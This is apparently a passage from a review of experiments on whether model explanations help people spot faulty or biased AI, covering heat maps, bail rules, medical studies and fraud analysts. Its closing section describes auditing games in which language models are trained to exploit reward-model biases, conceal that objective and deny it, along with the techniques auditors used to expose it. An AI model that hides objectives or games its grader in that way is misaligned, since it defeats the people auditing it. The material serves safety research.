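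People may also lack a reference for what a normal map looks like. Even for the sound model, only 30% of participants with Gradient and 40% with SmoothGrad said their reason was that the map highlighted what they expected. The 54 participants could at least compare maps from several models, which may have helped them rate the one that relied on backgrounds lower. An engineer with only one knee model can't make that comparison.

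Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only if they help people check the answer. Suppose an AI predicts that a maze has a way out. A person can't confirm this without solving the maze, but if the AI draws the path, the person can quickly trace it. Highlighted words in a film review don't let a person check the AI's answer in this way, because they may all be positive while the rest of the review is scathing.

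Fok and Weld list 29 experiments and ask whether people working with an AI did better than either could alone. They did in all five experiments where the explanation made the answer checkable. People with explanations also appeared to succeed in three of the other 24, but so did people without them. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known. They also list the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues as a failure, although people with heat maps did better than the classifier's automatic rule on ordinary photographs from the broad collection.

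The account also covers only single decisions, and Fok and Weld say that explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits. If the knee model makes a correct diagnosis for the wrong reason, a person deciding a single case may reject the diagnosis, but an engineer auditing the model needs to find that flaw.

Their idea can still be adapted to audits, where the engineer has to check whether the model relies on a certain feature. An explanation would help if it named a feature that the engineer could add or remove. This would explain why the students who looked for planted words in film reviews did better with highlighted words, which they could type in and test, than with a list of influential reviews.

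### An experiment to separate the causes

No published study seems to have compared all four causes directly. An experiment could do so by giving each participant one dog classifier, either sound or reliant on backgrounds, and using photographs that both classify correctly. The standard group would see labels and heat maps, and a control group would see only labels. Each of the other groups would get the standard display with one change:

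| Change to the display | Cause it would test |
|---|---|
| Hide the predicted labels | Correct labels reassure people and outweigh the map |
| Add a true caption naming the feature, such as "sky" or "ears" | The map doesn't show what the model is using |
| Add maps of the same photographs from a model known to be sound | People don't know what a normal map looks like |
| Let people replace the background and see the new prediction | People can't check what the map suggests |

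The experiment would measure how much more often people reject the defective model than the sound one. If a change increases that difference compared with the standard display, that is evidence for the corresponding cause. More than one change could help, since several causes could be present at once.

Another group should be able to replace the background without seeing a heat map, because that test might reveal the defect by itself. After judging the model, all participants should say what they think it relies on. Their answers would show who missed its reliance on the background and who noticed it but approved the model anyway.

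With seven displays and two models, the experiment would have 14 groups. At about 150 people per group, as in the earlier calculation for a 20-point improvement, it would need around 2,100 participants. To test whether familiarity with dogs matters, the researchers could repeat the experiment with invented animals and teach only half the participants the animals' names. To find out how accurate a map has to be before people can use it, they could also vary how far the highlights overlap the relevant region, as Baer and colleagues did.

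## When explanations raise confidence but not accuracy

An explanation that doesn't help reviewers find a fault may still make them surer of their verdict. The engineer with the knee model might approve it either way, but a tidy heat map could persuade them to skip further checks. This worry combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- *Confidence rose.* People with the explanation felt surer, or trusted the model more, than people without it.
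- *Accuracy did not rise.* People with the explanation were right no more often than people without it.
- *Confidence did not track accuracy.* People were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

Only studies with a control group can test whether explanations raised confidence or accuracy. Researchers can check whether confidence tracks accuracy by comparing people's confidence in their right and wrong answers, but without a control group they can't tell whether the explanation caused a mismatch. Chen and Talwalkar describe a study of matching papers with reviewers that found both higher confidence and worse decisions. Most other studies support only part of the claim that explanations raise confidence but not accuracy.

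### Equally sure when wrong

Kim and colleagues ran an early test in the paper that introduced TCAV. They trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in another it was always a random word. They then tested each classifier on photographs without captions to see what it relied on. A classifier that still did well had been using the photograph. For cabs, every classifier relied more on the photograph than on the caption.

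Fifty online workers then saw heat maps from one of these two classifiers, made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. In each of six tasks, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the classifier and how confident they were. They correctly identified whether the photograph or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rated themselves "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to double-check.

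The experiment doesn't show that heat maps raised confidence, because everyone saw them. Guessing is also a lenient baseline, since someone who assumed that a classifier recognises cabs from the cab itself would have been right about cabs without seeing any map. Yet workers who saw the maps from the classifier with matching captions rated the caption as more important for cabs, so the maps may have led some of them to abandon a correct assumption.

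People's confidence can reflect their accuracy well on one kind of question and poorly on another. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of simple models that predicted diseases. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged two statements, only one of which the explanation gave them enough information to assess, and they could reply "cannot infer". For example, a chart of how important each feature is to a model overall doesn't show whether a particular patient's blood test raised or lowered the predicted risk, but many people thought it did.

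Between 50% and 85% of people were right when the explanation contained the answer, depending on the type of explanation, but at most 39% recognised when the answer wasn't there. People best understood importance charts and plots of how the prediction changes with two features, but these were also among the types they most often drew unsupported conclusions from.

For all four explanation types, people who correctly answered questions the explanation could answer were more confident than people who got them wrong. On questions it couldn't answer, the pattern reversed, and for two types people who were wrong were significantly more confident. The question format may explain some of this reversal, because the right answer was "cannot infer", which an unsure person might also choose. The result still matters for debugging, because a TCAV chart with no bar for the hospital tag may reassure an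 engineer.

### Missing a large mistake

The best evidence that an explanation can make people less accurate comes from a task with no images. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for both groups. The simpler of two models used this formula:

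price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. Anyone who could see the formula could see why, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment is. The table shows people's average estimates in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants.

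| What people saw | Two-feature model | Eight-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals and its prediction | $1.48 million | $1.38 million |
| The prediction only | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |

People who saw the internals stayed about $125,000 closer to the bad prediction on average. The test statistics imply a small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.3 when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median. In both experiments, seeing the internals also made people less accurate about a real apartment that had sold for $649,000 but that the models priced at $1.1 to $1.2 million. People who had no model did better than those who had one.

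People can understand a model better and still be worse at correcting it. Those who saw the two-feature model's formula could guess its predictions to within $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 for those who saw only its past predictions.

The evidence on confidence is much weaker. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model on a five-point scale (0.23 standard deviations) than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. In the repeat, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations and not significant. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it covered the ten ordinary apartments rather than the ones the model had overpriced.

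Heat maps can lower accuracy too. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong one from five options. In the better-controlled of two experiments, 73% of answers were right without heat maps and 63% with them. In the other, where the same people could take part in both conditions, the figures were 81% and 73%.

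Some of the largest drops in accuracy were on mistakes that seemed to come from the background, the kind closest to a spurious feature. In one example, the classifier labeled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". Accuracy on such images fell from 59% to 41% with maps in the better-controlled experiment, which included only 18 of them. The four other options were random labels, so people could often identify the classifier's answer by thinking about the room. The maps may have drawn their attention away from it. People did slightly better with maps on mistakes that seemed to come from looking at only part of an object, or at the wrong object, but this could be chance. Shen and Huang did not measure confidence.

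### Trusting a model that deserves rejection

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. They wrote three sets of simple rules to explain the model. Each set matched at least 97% of the model's predictions, but the sets mentioned different features. In the main study, 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

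| What students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules that mention race, gender and criminal record | 10% |
| Rules that mention none of these | 70% |
| Rules that mention criminal record but not race or gender | 88% |

"Criminal record" here means previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

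An explanation can match a model's predictions and still name the wrong features when features are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. If the model answers "yes" when x₂ is positive, the rule "yes when x₁ is positive" always agrees with it, although the model never uses x₁. Similarly, if every badly damaged knee had a hospital tag and no other knee did, a rule based on damage would perfectly predict the output of a model that used only the tag.

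The students can't be blamed for missing evidence that the rules left out, and those who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model. The study therefore tests explanations that hide a defect, unlike the apartment experiments, where people overlooked a defect that was on the screen. It also had no group without an explanation, so although trust was higher at 88% than among people who saw the real model, we can't tell whether it was higher than it would have been with no explanation.

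The reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer can also serve as an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one such text each. Each text argued that the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was or was not morally acceptable. The researchers had edited some texts to remove an important step, contradict an earlier statement or invent a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

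| Reasoning text | Reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Allowing for the false alarms in the first row, people's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, but absences are generally harder to notice. The question about errors came first, so people might notice even fewer errors when reading such texts in ordinary use.

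In Park and colleagues' study, people who noticed an error sensibly trusted the model less, and the main problem was that many people missed the error. Among those who read a flawed text, average trust was 1.99 for people who reported an error and 3.12 for people who didn't, which is close to the 3.23 for texts without errors. Park and colleagues conclude instead that people often trust a model because they agree with its verdict, whatever the flaws in its reasoning, and trust and agreement were indeed closely correlated (0.82).

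The researchers also varied how confident the wording was. With confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Trust hardly changed. The researchers describe this as confident wording suppressing error detection. However, these percentages appear to include texts without planted errors, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed texts overall. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms.

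### Which study supports which claim

The evidence that explanations can fail to improve accuracy, or even reduce it, is much stronger than the evidence that they raise confidence.

| Study | Confidence or trust rose | Accuracy did not rise | Confidence did not track accuracy | Results against the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Not tested | Weak support: near chance, but no control group | Supported | None |
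| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Weak support: small rise in one of two experiments | Supported: worse on overpriced apartments | Not reported | People predicted the two-feature model better |
| Shen and Huang | Not measured | Supported: accuracy fell | Not measured | Small gains on two kinds of mistake, possibly chance |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Supported, compared with seeing the model itself | Supported, on the same comparison | Not measured | Rules that named race and gender kept trust low |
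| Xuan and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Supported for information the explanation lacked | Confidence tracked accuracy for information it contained |
| Park and colleagues | Not tested; confident wording left trust unchanged | Not tested; confident wording reduced reports of errors | Partial support: trust stayed high when people missed errors | Trust was much lower when people noticed errors |

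The data scientists missed most of the faults in the census table yet gave high confidence ratings. This is consistent with explanations raising confidence without improving accuracy, but the first study of these data scientists also had no control group.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The best-tested remedy is to warn people about unusual inputs. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly divided 800 new participants into four groups, which saw the two-feature model with or without its internals and with or without a warning. Beside two of the apartments, participants in the warning groups read that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

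| Apartment and model's prediction | What people saw | Estimate without warning | Estimate with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, $1.52 million | Internals and prediction | $1.43 million | $1.27 million |
| 726 square feet, $1.52 million | Prediction only | $1.32 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, $1.14 million | Internals and prediction | $1.03 million | $0.89 million |
| 350 square feet, $1.14 million | Prediction only | $0.92 million | $0.84 million |

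The warning moved all the estimates away from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the internals no longer hurt people's estimates for the first apartment. For the second, a gap of $50,000 remained, but it wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. But their warnings were unusually good, because they appeared only where the researchers knew the model was wrong and pointed to the features responsible. A real system would sometimes flag inputs the model had handled well, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to those false alarms.

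Asking people for their own judgement first may also help. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. Those who saw the internals were no longer worse at correcting the overpriced apartments than those who saw only predictions. But everyone in this experiment judged first, so the apparent benefit is based on a comparison with earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways, such as having a longer practice phase.

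Neither remedy would help much with the knee model, because its X-rays with tags aren't unusual and its grades are mostly right.

More specific questions might help reviewers notice what is missing from an explanation, but Park and colleagues tested this only with AI reviewers. The reviewer detected 31% of missing steps when asked generally whether a text contained an error, and 79% when given a list of the kinds of error to look for. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50%.

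Another approach is to let people question the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a tool that could produce different explanations on request, such as separate rules for defendants of different races. Only one trusted the bail model. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, and these students already had a reason to ask about race, unlike an engineer who doesn't suspect the hospital tag.

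## Clinicians and other experts facing a biased model

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, online workers or practitioners who build models, and few were experts in the model's subject matter. A doctor knows, for example, that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and so might notice a misplaced heat map that a lay person would accept. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023).

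### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong place

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each of them read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They assessed two patients without help, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

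Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these patients highlighted areas of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

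Without a model, clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The table shows how much each kind of help changed it, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps offset only about a fifth of the harm from the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. They seemed to help nearly as much with the standard model, so there is little sign that they exposed the bias. Most of the accuracy was lost because clinicians diagnosed more illnesses that the patients didn't have, which lowered their specificity (the share of absent conditions they correctly ruled out). Lay people showed the same over-reliance with the overpriced apartments.

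The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession. Clinicians might take more care with a real patient, but they would have less time to look at the heat map.

### Judging a patient or judging the model

The engineer with the knee model has to decide whether the model is fit for use, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' participants had to diagnose patients, and the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy. A clinician who noticed that a map highlighted bone could still reasonably think that an 82-year-old with a cough had pneumonia.

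Diagnostic accuracy is also a poor measure of how many clinicians noticed the fault. Those who noticed it and ignored the model would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time, as they were without help. The clinicians also saw only six predictions from a mixture of models, so they had little chance to discover that one model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. The study is good evidence that heat maps don't protect patients once a biased model is in use, but weaker evidence about what faults the same clinicians would find if a hospital gave them a hundred cases and asked them to look.

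A hospital that knows when a model is likely to be wrong could hide those predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who saw no heat maps. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction lowered the share of correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Hiding the prediction reversed part of that drop. But clinicians who read that the model "defers to you" left more conditions untreated than clinicians who worked without a model. The study used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would probably do worse.

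### Experience and explanations in other trials

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but trials disagree about how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

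In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable whether or not the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Inexperienced readers also rated 19 as unremarkable without the false mark, but only 7 with it. The study had only nine readers, so there were only a few at each level of experience.

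Experts can also read an image correctly and still follow bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

These three studies measured the effect of an AI's advice, not of explanations. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance with explanations. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

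*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the best counter-evidence to Jabbour and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the maps did more than increase their trust. However, the article accepts that explanations can't reliably reveal when a model depends on spurious correlations.

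Other trials found less benefit. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from adding the map could be due to chance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants generally became less accurate when a heat map appeared, then improved when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

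The kind of explanation may matter as much as the reader's expertise. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but did not help them assess how the AI had used those lesions to reach a cancer stage.

A model's mistakes may also be harder to spot from real heat maps than from the ones Jabbour and colleagues used. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two chest X-ray models at the hospital that supplied their training data and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, where 1 means the highlighting is spread evenly over the image. For one of the models, the typical value was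 about 1.6 whether a positive finding was right or wrong. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011.

No radiologists took part in that test. A radiologist might notice a mistake that this measure would not detect, such as a map that falls on the chest but highlights the wrong part of a lung. But the result suggests that looking for maps as plainly misplaced as those of Jabbour and colleagues would catch few errors in practice.

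### Fraud analysts with real transactions

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts doing their normal work with real data. The analysts approved or declined online purchases that were hard for a shop's fraud model to classify, half of which were fraudulent. They were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction data alone, 51.0% when they also saw the model's risk score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when they also saw both the score and an explanation of it.

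Explanations therefore seemed to offset some of the score's harm. But the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts did best without either the score or explanations.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), the fraud study that Chen and Talwalkar describe, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in conditions closer to their job. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the shop's real data, and analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague. The researchers also increased the sample to 500 purchases per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

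They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, because some mistakes cost more than others. By their estimate, blocking an honest $100 purchase costs the shop $80 in present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The measure adds up these losses and divides them by the revenue that perfect decisions would bring.

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
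|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but the explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. Real explanations did no better than fake ones. Analysts who used LIME made the most correct decisions but also lost the most revenue, so the choice of measure matters. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition.

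Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change removed the earlier benefit. Each condition also included only about 75 frauds, too few to tell whether the apparent ten-point drop in fraud caught was real, so the new result doesn't prove that explanations have no effect.

The experiment does give unusually direct evidence that explanations can raise professionals' confidence without improving their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. All three analysts saw the conditions in much the same order, so practice might have made them surer. But their confidence dropped again with the fake explanations, which came later, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole rise. They could evidently tell the fake explanations were poor, but their decisions with them were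 about as good as with the real ones.

As in the hospital study, the analysts judged individual cases. No one had planted a fault in the fraud model or asked them to find one.

### Experts with time to audit a model

Experts have found serious faults in models when their task was to examine the model itself. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this with COVID-19 detection models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, describes their method.

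The researchers already suspected a fault. COVID-19 was new, and developers had often taken all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so a model could predict the label just by recognizing the collection. The researchers trained models in the same way and found that performance fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals. Using heat maps and generated images, they then found that the models relied on features such as text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position.

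The heat maps helped the researchers identify the shortcuts, but they also had a suspicion and test data from elsewhere to guide them. Janizek said that "problems only become clear once you look at many images," and the researchers looked at far more images than a clinician sees in a vignette study.

For skin cancer, the group developed a procedure that doesn't require a suspicion. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps:

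1. For each classifier, train an image generator to alter a photograph of a mole or similar mark until the classifier calls one version benign and another malignant.
2. Show both versions to two dermatologists without telling them which is which or which classifier is involved.
3. Ask which version looks more like melanoma and what differs between them. The dermatologists answered in their own words at first, and later could also choose from a list built from those answers.
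4. Count how often each difference appears and in which direction it moves the classifier.

All five classifiers responded to darker pigment in the mole, which dermatologists also use. But some also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the photograph. To test the effect of the tint, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's malignancy score and raised another's, as the dermatologists' answers had suggested.

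Heat maps would probably have missed much of this because, as Lee points out in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), the relevant features of skin overlap. The dermatologists also had an easier job than Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, because they only had to describe differences between two pictures, not work out what a coloured patch meant while treating a patient.

The procedure is slow. With 192 photographs and five classifiers, each dermatologist compared 960 pairs, which would take about 24 hours at the reported pace. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train. Some findings were also ambiguous. For example, darker surrounding skin made classifiers more likely to predict cancer, but the generated images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting.

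Neither audit had a comparison group, such as dermatologists who spent the same 24 hours with heat maps or with ordinary photographs sorted by each classifier's output. The sorted photographs would be an especially useful comparison, because lay people in the block-animal study by Sixt and colleagues did almost as well with sorted images alone as with altered ones. DeGrave and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs differ in too many ways to show which differences matter, but they did not test this with dermatologists. Because they audited existing classifiers instead of planting faults, they also can't tell how many faults the dermatologists missed.

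## Experiments on finding behaviours planted in language models

Researchers who test ways of auditing language models often plant a fault themselves, as experimenters did with image classifiers. They do this in an auditing game, where one party trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another, who doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it.

The hidden behaviour might be a habit of flattering users or a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some behaviours appear only in certain conversations, so auditors have to work out what to ask, whereas reviewers in the image studies received a set of test pictures. A language model can also answer questions about itself, so researchers often train it to deny having the behaviour.

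### A model that exploited its grader

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They planted an objective related to how developers train chatbots. During training, a second program called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the scoring has errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of being helpful.

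Anthropic researchers taught a version of Claude about a set of 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that they first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed the biases. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

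The other five biases appeared only in the documents. If the model also acted on these, it had probably learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits. An openly available copy of the model passed this check in Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights (its internal parameters) and samples of its training data all uncovered the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed despite extensive efforts.

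VentureBeat describes two techniques that exposed the objective. The first had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to conceal the objective only when speaking as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote revealed the objective in 1.2% of samples. The second, related technique had the model complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and it worked in 11.4% of samples.

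The other technique used a sparse autoencoder. Some of the features it extracted from the network's activity were related to the hidden objective and were active even when the question was harmless.

### What four teams can show

The objective was so specific that the winning teams are unlikely to have named it by luck. But the result is weak evidence that they needed interpretability tools. If access to the weights made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without them. The winners also had the training data, which contained documents about the invented biases, so they could have found the objective by searching the data. The game didn't measure false alarms, because the teams were never given a model without a planted objective.

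Later experiments used AI agents to compare tools on the same model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to the agents' success. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a more complicated way to search the training data.

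Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some counter-evidence from a newer tool, the natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first turns an activation, the list of numbers that represents the network's internal state at one point in a text, into a written description. The second estimates the original numbers from that description, and training rewards descriptions that make the estimate accurate. Agents with this tool were better at finding planted behaviours than agents without it, and they could succeed without the training data.

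The tool had some advantages, though. It began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights contained some knowledge of the documents. The researchers also applied it to a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would not have had that earlier finding to guide the choice of layer. The descriptions often make false claims about the text, so the researchers rely more on recurring themes than on details.

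The open replication used an ordinary sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the documents. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a needless decimal place. But in the unaltered model, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it. The researchers say they don't know whether finding it would have helped a team. The tricks with the imaginary user and the third-person text almost never worked on the replicated model, although its makers had tried to plant the same objective.

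### Agents in place of human auditors

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because auditors can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. An AI agent can start from scratch hundreds of times, with or without a given tool, so researchers can measure uplift, which is how much the tool improves success on the same task.

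Agents are imperfect substitutes for people. Anthropic's agent solved the Marks game in 13% of single attempts, partly because it fixated on early ideas. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Human auditors fixate too, but the agent also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't. Anthropic therefore warns against drawing confident conclusions from agents' results about which tools would help people.

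In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. Half of the models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained models on evasive answers, and the tougher one also trained them to avoid confessions they had previously made.

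The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for 896 attempts per tool, and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text outside the chat format), with a helper | 58.0% |
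| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent writes the start of the model's answer), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The "helper" is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Honesty steering is intended to make the network's answers more honest by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity.

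The five tools that read or altered the network's internals were honesty steering, a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words the network would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation.

On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, these five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool of any kind improved success by more than 2.1 points.

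Interpretability tools did make a large difference in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also succeeded in 15 attempts with prefilling and a helper, which don't require access to the model's internals.

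### Why good evidence did not help the agent

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often did not use tools that worked. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it without a helper. When it could prefill an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

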